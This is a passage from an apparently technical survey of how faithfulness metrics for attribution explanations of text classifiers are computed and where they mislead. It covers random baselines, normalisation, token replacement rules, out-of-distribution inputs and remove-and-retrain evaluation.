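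Insertion is particularly appealing for images. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) reports that scattered noise distorted an image classifier's prediction more than fine changes within a detailed region did. A heatmap with scattered top pixels could then do well in a deletion test because deleting them damages the image, even if they mattered little to the original prediction. The paper therefore proposes a test that inserts regions instead. The closest equivalent for text is sufficiency, but it has a similar problem, since five words taken from a long review are also an odd input.

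A test can also delete the lowest-ranked tokens first. Deleting the eight lowest-ranked tokens of a ten-token text leaves the top two, so this produces the insertion curve in reverse. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) computes sufficiency this way, deleting one token at a time until none is left. Its average includes inputs that still contain 60 to 90% of the text, which ERASER's cut-offs skip, so its sufficiency values are not on ERASER's scale either.

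### What random scores achieve

A comprehensiveness of .43 means little unless the evaluator knows what score a worthless attribution would get, because deleting half of a text often weakens a prediction whichever half it is. The usual reference is a *random baseline*, the metric's value when tokens are scored at random. One random ranking of a short text can score well by chance, so DeYoung and colleagues average over ten runs.

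Suppose that, over many random rankings of the ten-token review, deleting the top tokens leaves average probabilities of .85, .80 and .65, and keeping only the top tokens gives .55, .60 and .65. The two values at 50% must match because deleting a random half of the tokens leaves a random half. The random baseline is then .13 for comprehensiveness and .30 for sufficiency. Both attributions beat it on both measures, by .30 and .37 on comprehensiveness and by .18 and .10 on sufficiency.

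Random baselines vary widely between datasets. In ERASER, random scores had a sufficiency of .33 on film reviews and .49 on the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, so an attribution with a sufficiency of .33 would be no better than chance on the reviews but clearly better on the sentence pairs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random scores had a comprehensiveness of .000 and a sufficiency of .005, which looks nearly perfect. The model was poor at the task, and its output barely changed whichever tokens it received. A deletion test reveals little about attributions when the prediction hardly depends on the text, and DeYoung and colleagues found only marginal differences between attributions in such models.

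An attribution can do worse than the random baseline. Samek and colleagues tested heatmaps made from the size of the gradient on two sets of photographs with the same classifier. These heatmaps initially did better than random ordering on photographs from the collection the classifier was trained on, but worse on photographs from another collection. They think this happened because the classifier's local behaviour is unreliable for images unlike its training data. They also found a smaller gap between the random baseline and the other heatmaps on cluttered scenes, which contain evidence for the class almost everywhere. A small lead over the random baseline can therefore result from evenly spread evidence as well as from a weak attribution.

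### The prediction on an empty input

Suppose a second classifier also gives the ten-token review a probability of .90, but was trained on mostly positive reviews and gives an empty text .80. Deleting every word lowers the probability by only .10. An attribution that identified all the evidence this model uses might score around .10 on comprehensiveness, less than the .13 that random scores get with the first classifier. Its sufficiency would also look excellent, because almost any rationale, even an empty one, keeps the probability around .80.

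Carton and colleagues found this effect in a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and had learned to predict "no attack" by default. People who look for attacks mark nothing in harmless comments, so the human rationale for "makes sense . have a good one ." was empty. It scored .97 on a version of sufficiency where 1 is best, and zero on comprehensiveness. The near-perfect sufficiency score reflects what the model predicts when given no text.

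To correct for this, Carton and colleagues divide by the *null difference*, which is the fall in probability when the model goes from the full text to an empty input:

null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty input))

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

Negative falls are set to zero before normalisation, and the results are limited to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is then better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An empty rationale gets a normalised sufficiency of 0, and a rationale that consists of the whole text gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1.

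For the ten-token review, the null difference is .90 − .50 = .40. Dividing the falls by .40 gives:

| Tokens | Attention, comprehensiveness | Gradient, comprehensiveness | Attention, sufficiency | Gradient, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | .75 | 1.00 | .50 | .25 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 (from 1.25) | .75 | .50 |
| Top 5 | 1.00 (from 1.50) | 1.00 (from 1.50) | .88 | .75 |
| Average | .92 | 1.00 | .71 | .50 |

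The ranking is the same as before, but the upper limit hides part of the gradient attribution's lead. With two tokens deleted, the prediction fell by .50 for the gradient attribution and .40 for attention, yet both score 1.00. A fall can exceed the null difference because the empty input does not give the lowest prediction. After five tokens are deleted, the classifier rates the remaining text as probably negative, at .30, whereas it rates an empty text as neutral, at .50. The empty input is still a reasonable reference point for the scale.

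The scores also depend on whether the evaluator averages or divides first. If the evaluator averages the falls and then divides, attention gets 1.08 and the gradient attribution 1.25, and capping both at 1 produces a tie. Zhao and Aletras average the normalised scores over the five usual cut-offs, and their formula for comprehensiveness has no upper limit. They define the empty input as a sequence of zeroed embeddings, whereas Carton and colleagues remove the words and keep the special tokens. A model may give these two inputs different probabilities, which would change the null difference.

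A small null difference makes the normalised scores unstable. If an empty input lowers the model's output by only .03, a fall of .01, which could easily be noise, becomes a normalised comprehensiveness of .33.

Even with normalisation, the scores depend heavily on the model. Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, and scored the same human-marked words after successive passes through the training data. The model's accuracy settled after one pass, but the normalised scores kept fluctuating. Since the words never changed, the fluctuation came from the model. Most of it was modest, but they warn that it could determine the result of a close comparison.

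### Searching for each model's limits

Edin and colleagues show why the empty input cannot explain all of the differences between models. They compare two linear models with four inputs that are each on (1) or off (0):

f₁ = .2x₁ + .3x₂ + .1x₃ + .4x₄

f₂ = .0x₁ + .1x₂ + .7x₃ + .2x₄

With all inputs on, both models output 1, and each input's true contribution is its coefficient. Switching the inputs off from largest contribution to smallest lowers f₁'s output by a cumulative .4, .7, .9 and 1.0, an average of .75. f₂'s output falls by .7, .9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of .90. Both attributions are exactly right, but f₂ gets the better score because it relies mostly on one input. Carton and colleagues' normalisation makes no difference here, since the null difference is 1 for both models.

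Interactions between inputs can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues also consider a model in which either of two inputs is enough and a model that needs both:

f₃ = .7(x₁ or x₂) + .3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = .7(x₁ and x₂) + .3(x₃ and x₄)

Across all deletion orders, AOPC ranges from .325 to .60 for f₃ and from .65 to .925 for f₄. The worst possible ranking for f₄ therefore has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for f₃.

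Their remedy, *normalised AOPC*, places a score within the range that is possible for the same model and the same input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values. (Sufficiency keeps its original direction here, so lower is better, unlike in Carton and colleagues' version.)

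When evidence is redundant, there may be no ranking that achieves the best possible score on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For f₃, the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ has the highest possible comprehensiveness, .60, because it removes both inputs from the more valuable pair first, but its sufficiency is .40. The ranking x₂, x₄, x₁, x₃, which starts with one input from each pair, has the best possible sufficiency, .325, but its comprehensiveness is only .425.

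Edin and colleagues find the exact limits by trying every order in which the tokens can be deleted. A ten-token text has about 3.6 million orders, so they do this only for texts of up to 12 tokens. For longer texts they use *beam search*, which builds the orders one token at a time. At each step, it extends each order it has kept by every remaining token, runs the model, and keeps only the best few. They run the search once for the upper limit and once for the lower.

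The number of deletion orders that beam search keeps, called the beam size, has to be large enough to catch interactions between tokens. In f₃, no single deletion changes the output, so a search that keeps only one order has to break a tie. If it deletes x₃ first, it deletes x₄ next, because only that deletion now lowers the output. It then estimates the upper limit as .40 instead of .60. Edin and colleagues double the beam size until the limits stop changing. A size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a set of short news articles sorted by topic, needed 1,000. They suspect that several words have to be deleted together before the AG-News models change their predictions, but they haven't confirmed this.

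The search takes a lot of computation because the number of model runs grows with the beam size times the square of the text length. With a beam size of 5, a 100-token text took about a minute on a large graphics processor and a 512-token text about ten minutes. By the same formula, a 37-word news article with a beam size of 1,000 needs about as many runs as the 512-token text.

Edin and colleagues applied the method to twelve publicly available classifiers and eight attributions, including last-layer attention. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was around .3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around .8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of .25 is therefore nearly the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

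They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attributions, comprehensiveness | Attributions, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | .87 | .47 | .97 | .97 |
| SST-2 | .89 | .43 | .90 | .92 |
| IMDB | .93 | .72 | .99 | .97 |
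| SNLI | .71 | 1.00 | .81 | .86 |
| AG-News | .25 | .67 | .90 | .83 |

Normalisation changed how models ranked on faithfulness much more than how attributions ranked within a model. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, for example, the model rankings before and after normalisation had a correlation of .25, which means that more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of models stayed the same and a few attributions changed places.

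Normalisation subtracts the same number from every score on a text and divides by the same number, so it cannot change how attribution methods rank on that text. It can still change how they rank on average, because texts with a narrow range gain weight. Suppose AOPC can range from 0 to .8 on one text and from 0 to .2 on another. A method that scores .60 and .05 has a higher raw average than one that scores .40 and .15 (.33 against .28). After normalisation, the second method has the higher average (.63 against .50).

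Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare raw AOPC between models, often to argue that a new training method makes a model's explanations more faithful. Such a method may instead have led the model to rely on fewer words, as f₂ does. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising the scores in every comparison between models, even models that differ only in their random training seed. They consider raw scores acceptable for ranking attributions for a single model, but caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

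Large differences between models can remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX was the best attribution for both a BERT and a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews, but its normalised comprehensiveness was .75 for BERT and only .44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that RoBERTa may combine words in ways that violate the assumptions behind most attributions, such as the assumption that words contribute independently. The limits also apply only to deleting a token by replacing it with a mask token. Cutting the token out would have given the model different inputs and could have produced different limits.

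## Choosing what stands in for a deleted token

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both require deleting tokens from a transformer's input, and there are several ways to do this. If "not" is deleted from "it was not dull", the model could receive the three remaining words, or four positions with something uninformative in the third. The *replacement rule* determines which input the model receives, and it can change the score even when the model, the attribution and the cut-offs stay the same.

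### The common rules

The simplest rule is to cut the token out and put nothing in its place, as the ERASER benchmark does. Cutting "not" out of "it was not dull" leaves "it was dull", which is grammatical but means the opposite. It also moves "dull" from the fourth position to the third and puts it next to "was". Cutting "with" out of "a film with superb acting" breaks the grammar but removes very little evidence.

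Many evaluators instead replace the deleted token with a *mask token*, the placeholder that marked missing words for BERT to fill in during its first stage of training. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) argues that mask tokens make scores too low because the model has learned to replace them with words that fit the context. It prefers the *unknown-word token*, which stands for text outside the model's vocabulary, and gives an example in which this token disturbs the attention among the remaining words less than cutting does.

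*Blocking attention* leaves the token in the text but stops every position from attending to it. In the earlier example, "dull" put .7 of its attention weight on "not". Blocking "not" and rescaling the remaining weights puts .67 on "dull" itself and .17 on each of the other two words. Evaluators also zero attention weights in a different experiment, which tests attention itself. A *zero embedding* replaces the token's embedding with zeros, but other positions can still attend to it.

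| Replacement rule | Length and positions | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | Text shortens, later tokens move up | Nothing, so the words on either side become neighbours |
| Mask token | Unchanged | A placeholder for a missing word |
| Unknown-word token | Unchanged | A placeholder for an unfamiliar word |
| Blocked attention | Unchanged | A token that no position can draw on |
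| Zero embedding | Unchanged | An all-zero vector that other positions can draw on |

Evaluators have not agreed on how to delete a token. Liu and colleagues average their results over cutting tokens out, blocking attention to them and replacing them with mask tokens. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for large language models, replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace characters.

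An example from Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, shows how much the rule can matter. A sentiment classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a probability of .991 of being positive. Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Removing the tokens in order of rank gave these probabilities:

| Tokens removed | Unknown-word token | Cutting out |
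|---|---|---|
| 1 | .976 | .986 |
| 2 | .964 | .964 |
| 3 | .717 | .880 |
| 4 | .860 | .942 |
| 5 | .948 | .946 |

Replacing tokens with the unknown-word token lowers the probability by .10 on average, and cutting them out lowers it by .05, so the same ranking gets twice the comprehensiveness score with replacement. The probability also rises again after the third removal. When only the word "words" is left, the classifier is about 95% confident that the review is positive, although nothing in the text supports this.

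### Missing evidence and broken text

A film-review classifier learns from whole sentences. A sentence with half its words missing is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those in the training data, and training didn't teach the model how to respond to it. So when the predicted probability falls after a deletion, as it did when "Tuesday" was deleted from a film review, the gap may have contributed to the fall as well as the lost evidence.

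The damage may depend on which tokens an attribution picks. If it were the same for every attribution, it would matter less, because it would raise all the scores equally, including the random baseline. For example, suppose one attribution picks three neighbouring words that carry .30 of the evidence, and another picks three scattered words that carry .25. Cutting out the neighbours leaves one break in the text, while cutting out the scattered words leaves three. If each break adds .05 to the score, the first attribution scores .35 and the second scores .40, although the first found more of the evidence. An attribution that ranks function words such as "with" and "of" highly could benefit in the same way, since these words hold sentences together.

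Broken text can also raise the probability. A classifier that shifts towards "positive" when the text is broken, as the one above did, will understate the effect of deletions in positive reviews and overstate it in negative ones.

There is little direct evidence on whether the damage from deleting tokens depends on which attribution chose them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) provide the closest in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, where they tested the language model Gemma-2b on film-review snippets. They deleted the 10 to 50% of tokens that each attribution ranked highest, and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model rated it less likely than 99% of the original texts. With the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, 19.9% of the texts were out-of-distribution when a gradient attribution chose the tokens, compared with 32.8% for leave-one-out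 and 81.4% for KernelSHAP, a perturbation attribution related to LIME.

The model, the rule and the sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the tokens that each attribution picked. In the study's main test, KernelSHAP did only slightly better than random scores on these snippets. A deletion test could therefore give a weak attribution a higher score because deleting its tokens breaks the text. It is unclear whether this happens, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not compare comprehensiveness scores or test any attention attribution.

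Perturbation attributions also depend on what replaces a deleted token, because they delete tokens to compute their scores. Madsen and colleagues note that out-of-distribution inputs can make an otherwise sound method, such as leave-one-out, unfaithful. The same method may still do well in a deletion test that deletes tokens the same way. Huang and Chan expect Value Zeroing to be the theoretical upper bound in tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a token. That claim seems too strong when evidence is redundant, because Value Zeroing then misses words that matter only in combination. Still, sharing a replacement rule with the metric is enough of an advantage that evaluators should check whether any of the attributions does so.

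### Why the model's random seed can affect the score

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual complaint about broken text too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, the probability clearly fell because the evaluator replaced some tokens. Asking what would have happened if the model had been familiar with such inputs means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

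Their own objection is that importance scores computed from out-of-distribution inputs are *socially misaligned*, a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data about the evidence for each class. On out-of-distribution inputs, however, the model's output also depends on its random initial weights, the order of its training examples, and its *prior*, meaning the tendencies that its design and training settings give it regardless of the data.

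Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If the evaluator replaces the deleted word with a mask token, the input becomes a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose the model gives "superb" a .95 probability of being positive. If one random seed leads it to give the mask token .70, "superb" gets an importance of .25. If another seed leads to .30, "superb" gets .65. The two models could make the same prediction for every word in the dictionary and still produce very different explanations. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are subject to the same unwanted influences because they depend on the same kind of input.

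The argument makes a good case that the leak exists, but its size has to come from measurement.

### Which rules disturb the model most

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models, with different random seeds, on each of two datasets, SST-2 (film-review snippets) and SNLI (sentence pairs). They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy under different rules for handling the gaps. They tried cutting the tokens out, replacing them with mask tokens, blocking attention to them and setting their embeddings to zero. They also tried *marginalising*, which fills the gaps with words sampled from a language model and combines the classifier's outputs over ten samples. Because every rule removed a random selection of the same size, they took lower accuracy as a sign that the rule made the input more unusual.

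Blocked attention and mask tokens disturbed the models least. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, BERT lost up to 10.5 points more with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more when tokens were cut out than when attention to them was blocked. Marginalising was regularly more than ten points behind the best rule, even though it produces the most natural text.

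That last result needs some caution because marginalising was so slow that Hase and colleagues used only one random deletion of each text, while for the other rules they took the majority prediction over ten. A sampled word can also bring in false evidence, such as "terrible" where the review had "superb". The good result for mask tokens is compatible with the objection that the model fills them in. If BERT can work out a missing word from its context, accuracy stays high partly because the deletion has not removed all the evidence.

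The recommendation also may not apply to other kinds of model. In the instruction-following Gemma, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that mask and unknown-word tokens made 93 to 100% of the texts out-of-distribution, compared with 63 to 81% for blocked attention. Gemma was trained to predict the next token, not to fill gaps. When they fine-tuned Gemma to classify the snippets, at most 2.3% of the texts counted as out-of-distribution under any of these methods. They interpret this as robustness, but fine-tuning could also have weakened the model's ability to tell ordinary text from broken text, in which case their detector would have missed some of the damage.

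Instead of deleting the top-ranked tokens, a second language model, called an editor, can rewrite them to suggest another class. With the best two editors, at most 2.6% of the rewritten texts were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model. But rewriting changes what the test measures, because the editor adds evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for the original one. The editor may also learn to exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

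### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues propose *Counterfactual Training*, which trains the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. Every batch includes a second copy of each text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On incomplete texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared. The main exception was a 2.2-point difference between blocked attention and zero embeddings when 80% of the tokens were removed.

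Hase and colleagues argue that the model learns to make a prediction from the remaining evidence that is suitably uncertain, because other evidence may be missing. This is their reply to the objection that "it was not dull" should no longer have the label "positive" once "not" is deleted.

This method evaluates the same model that performs the task, unlike tests that train a new model after deleting the top tokens. But it only helps developers who can train that model themselves, because anyone who retrained an existing classifier would end up explaining a different one. The random deletions in training also differ from deletions based on an attribution. Training on deletions based on real explanations could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs. When Hase and colleagues tried this on a small scale, the scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models.

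They then compared explanation methods on ordinary and counterfactually trained BERT models. Anchors, one of these methods, looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Others search directly for the set of tokens with the best score on the metric. *Random search* tries random sets and keeps the best one. *Parallel local search* runs ten searches side by side, each of which swaps kept tokens for hidden ones and accepts a swap only if the score improves. Most methods, including those below, had about 1,000 model runs per explanation. On SNLI, where lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, the results were:

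| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .20 | .27 | .82 | .75 |
| Integrated gradients | .44 | .33 | .34 | .43 |
| Anchors | .12 | .31 | .56 | .49 |
| Random search | −.02 | .15 | .87 | .85 |
| Parallel local search | −.02 | .14 | .88 | .86 |

Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary models but worse on the counterfactually trained ones. With counterfactual training, integrated gradients improves on both measures, while every other method in the table gets worse. Making incomplete texts familiar to a model therefore changes the methods' scores by different amounts and can reverse a ranking. Some of these changes may not come from the metric, because the two sets of models could rely on different words and their explanations also differ.

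The search methods easily get good scores when inputs are unfamiliar to the model. On ordinary models, random search found a few tokens that made the model slightly more confident than the full sentence pair did, which is why sufficiency was negative. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, random search's comprehensiveness fell from .56 on ordinary models to .32 on counterfactually trained ones. Hase and colleagues think out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to find token sets that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring ordinary models for seeming easier to explain.

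Hase and colleagues found that parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, the best of the attributions they tested, lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to .22. This makes LIME a poor way to get good sufficiency scores, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since the searches optimise the same metric used to evaluate them. Hase and colleagues discuss a model that decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. A search could return a single 8, which preserves the prediction even though the model counted every digit. They answer that the metric is then at fault as a definition of importance, and that someone who wants all the digits should define a different objective and search for that.

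None of these experiments included an attention attribution, so they leave open how much attention's scores would change.

### A wrapper that recognises incomplete texts

If training doesn't determine how a model responds to text with deleted tokens, someone could choose that response to get a high score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The title refers to the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

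Hsia and colleagues use the example review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier gives it a .7 probability of being positive. Removing the rationale (the words the explanation selects) leaves "I this movie. The" and lowers the probability to .4, so comprehensiveness is .3. Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around the classifier. A second model, the *case detector*, classifies each input as a complete text, a rationale on its own, or a text without its rationale. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier. For a text without its rationale, it sets the probability of the original class to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to .7. For a rationale on its own, it sets the probability to 1, which gives the best possible sufficiency.

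They tested the wrapper with BERT models, using the top 10% of tokens as the rationale and training a separate detector for each attribution. Comprehensiveness rose sharply:

| Attribution | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .18 | .89 | .05 | .59 |
| Integrated gradients | .26 | .83 | .03 | .73 |
| LIME | .38 | .82 | .09 | .73 |

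Accuracy on these datasets did not change. Across all datasets, the detectors recognised 99% of the complete texts, so the predictions and explanations were nearly always the same as before. On the film reviews, the wrapper reversed the order of the three attributions. Sufficiency improved less, by an average of .05 on the film reviews and .20 on BoolQ. The rationales for the film reviews already kept the model's confidence at about 86%, so there was little room for improvement.

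Random scores benefited too. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, their comprehensiveness rose from .10 to .75, far above the .31 that LIME reached without the wrapper. (The tables print identical rows for random scores on film reviews and BoolQ, which looks like a copying error, so MultiRC is the safer example.)

Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, so an evaluator comparing attributions for an ordinary classifier need not suspect one. For that use, the study proves that a high score can come from the model's response to broken text, but not that it usually does. The case against the metric is stronger when researchers compare models or train them to score well, because training could unintentionally produce a milder form of the same behavior.

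Ordinary models differ widely in how they respond to incomplete texts. Crothers and colleagues took a BERT and a RoBERTa model that were about equally good at detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, and replaced the tokens of each comment one by one with the unknown-word token. BERT's prediction never changed on 9% of the comments, while RoBERTa's never changed on 86%. About nine in ten comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's stability may be a strength. But it would give RoBERTa's explanations a worse score on a deletion test. Crothers and colleagues advise against using such scores to compare models, but consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. The uneven damage in Gemma suggests that even this narrower use needs checking.

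A metric can still be gamed when its inputs are familiar. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which scores rationales with a separate model trained on randomly incomplete texts. They picked ten words per film review using only the predicted class and how often each word occurred with each class in the training data. Apart from the predicted class, these explanations therefore contained no information about the model they were supposed to explain. From the ten words alone, the evaluator model identified the right class 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% on complete texts. The researchers had treated a drop of more than 10% as the sign of an explanation that merely encodes the prediction, so these explanations passed.

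### Checking the ranking under several rules

An evaluator can repeat the deletion test under several replacement rules, without changing the model, and check whether the attributions keep the same ranking. This takes little computation because most attributions need computing only once. With five cut-offs, comprehensiveness and sufficiency together take ten model runs on altered texts for each attribution, so three rules take thirty. By comparison, a single LIME explanation in the experiments of Hase and colleagues took almost a thousand runs.

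The evaluator needs to recompute the random baseline under each rule, along with the prediction on an empty input if the scores are normalised. Reporting each rule separately also helps. The average that Liu and colleagues use makes the result less dependent on one rule, but it can hide disagreement between rules. If one attribution leads by .10 with mask tokens and trails by .08 when the evaluator cuts tokens out, averaging the two gives it a lead of .01, even though the rules disagree about which attribution is better.

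Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran this kind of check with three editors and four simpler rules: removing tokens, replacing them with unknown-word tokens, replacing them with mask tokens, and blocking attention to them. For each text, they ranked attributions by how many tokens had to change before the prediction did. In the fine-tuned Gemma, all seven rules produced similar rankings. In the instruction-following version, only the editors agreed closely with one another, while the simpler rules gave inconsistent rankings. An evaluator who used only one of the simpler rules on that model would not have known that another would rank the attributions differently.

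Agreement between rules is weaker evidence than disagreement, because scattered deletions leave more gaps than neighbouring ones under every simple rule. A random baseline with the same pattern of gaps can help. If an attribution removes three separate words, the evaluator removes three separate words at random, and if it removes a three-word phrase, the evaluator removes a random three-word phrase. If an attribution beats ordinary random scores but not this baseline, its advantage probably comes from the pattern of gaps.

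## Retraining the model or deleting softly

A deletion test is unreliable when the model was never trained on incomplete text, and no replacement rule fully solves that problem. Some evaluators therefore train new models on the incomplete texts, or train a single model to handle missing tokens. Others delete fewer tokens, or only part of each token.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure for image classifiers called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

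1. Compute the attribution for every input in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each input, such as 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and with random rankings for comparison.

A good attribution should make the accuracy of the new models fall faster than random rankings do.

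When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Classifiers retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the first classifier's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

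They also built a toy dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst ranking, which puts the twelve useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 attributions on three image collections, which took 2,700 training runs, five on each of 540 altered datasets.

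### Redundant words and the recursive version

Suppose a classifier relies on "great" in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." An attribution that ranks "great" first is correct. But ROAR masks "great" and trains a new classifier, which can learn to use "liked" instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the attribution looks no better than random scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a flat accuracy curve can mean either a poor attribution or redundant evidence.

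Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and made it recursive in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, recompute the attribution with the new model, and mask the next 10%. If a text contains both "great" and "liked", a faithful attribution should rank "liked" highly once "great" is masked, so "liked" is masked soon after. Recursion matters most for long, repetitive texts. On hospital records averaging about 2,200 tokens, simple gradients beat random masking only in the recursive version.

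Masking in steps of 10% can still leave redundant words in place. When integrated gradients chose the tokens to mask in these records, RoBERTa's performance was 65% after one step of about 51 tokens, but 55% after ten tokens masked one at a time. Masking every token one at a time would require a new model for each token. Even with steps of 10%, scoring one attribution on one dataset over five random seeds requires 45 retrained models, one per seed at each level from 10% to 90% masking.

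Madsen and colleagues summarise the result as a *relative area between curves*, or RACU:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

Suppose performance with 0, 50 and 100% of tokens masked is 90, 80 and 50 for random rankings, and 90, 60 and 50 for an attribution. The area between the two curves is 10 and the largest possible area is 25, so RACU is 40%. A RACU of zero means the attribution is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse.

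They tested attention in a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. Its single attention layer gives one weight per token, so the scores need no conversion. RACU, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (hospital records) | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
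| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST (review snippets) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial questions) | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the eight datasets, but SNLI is the only one where its confidence interval does not overlap with any other method's. On SST, its score is less than half that of integrated gradients. The study supports the claim that attention can be faithful, which earlier work had rejected, but it does not show that attention is the best choice in general.

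These results also do not carry over to transformers. The study included RoBERTa but left out its attention weights, because there is no single accepted way to turn many heads into one score per token. The other attributions scored very differently on the two architectures. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9 with the BiLSTM and 56.7 with RoBERTa.

### Why a retrained model is a poor witness

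ROAR cannot show whether a heat map correctly explains a deployed classifier, because after the first deletion every accuracy figure comes from another model with different weights. The recursive version moves even further from the deployed model, since from the second step on the attributions also explain the retrained models. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. Their scores describe an architecture on a task, and the confidence intervals indicate what to expect from any one trained model. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses both kinds of test on images, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

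A method can find those features without using any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates this with two coin flips and a label that copies the first. Suppose an attribution marks the first flip for half the models and the second flip for the other half. Replacing it with a fixed ranking that always puts the first flip first discards all information about the models, yet ROAR then gives the best possible score because it removes the label's only source every time.

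Song and colleagues found a similar effect on real images. They blurred heatmaps with a standard filter, which cannot add information about the classifier, and in 76 of 81 comparisons the blurred version got a better average ROAR score. Blurring seems to help because it groups the top-ranked pixels into patches. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels were removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed. These experiments did not include text, and a sentence cannot be blurred in quite the same way. But an attribution that spreads its scores over neighbouring words might gain a similar advantage by removing whole phrases.

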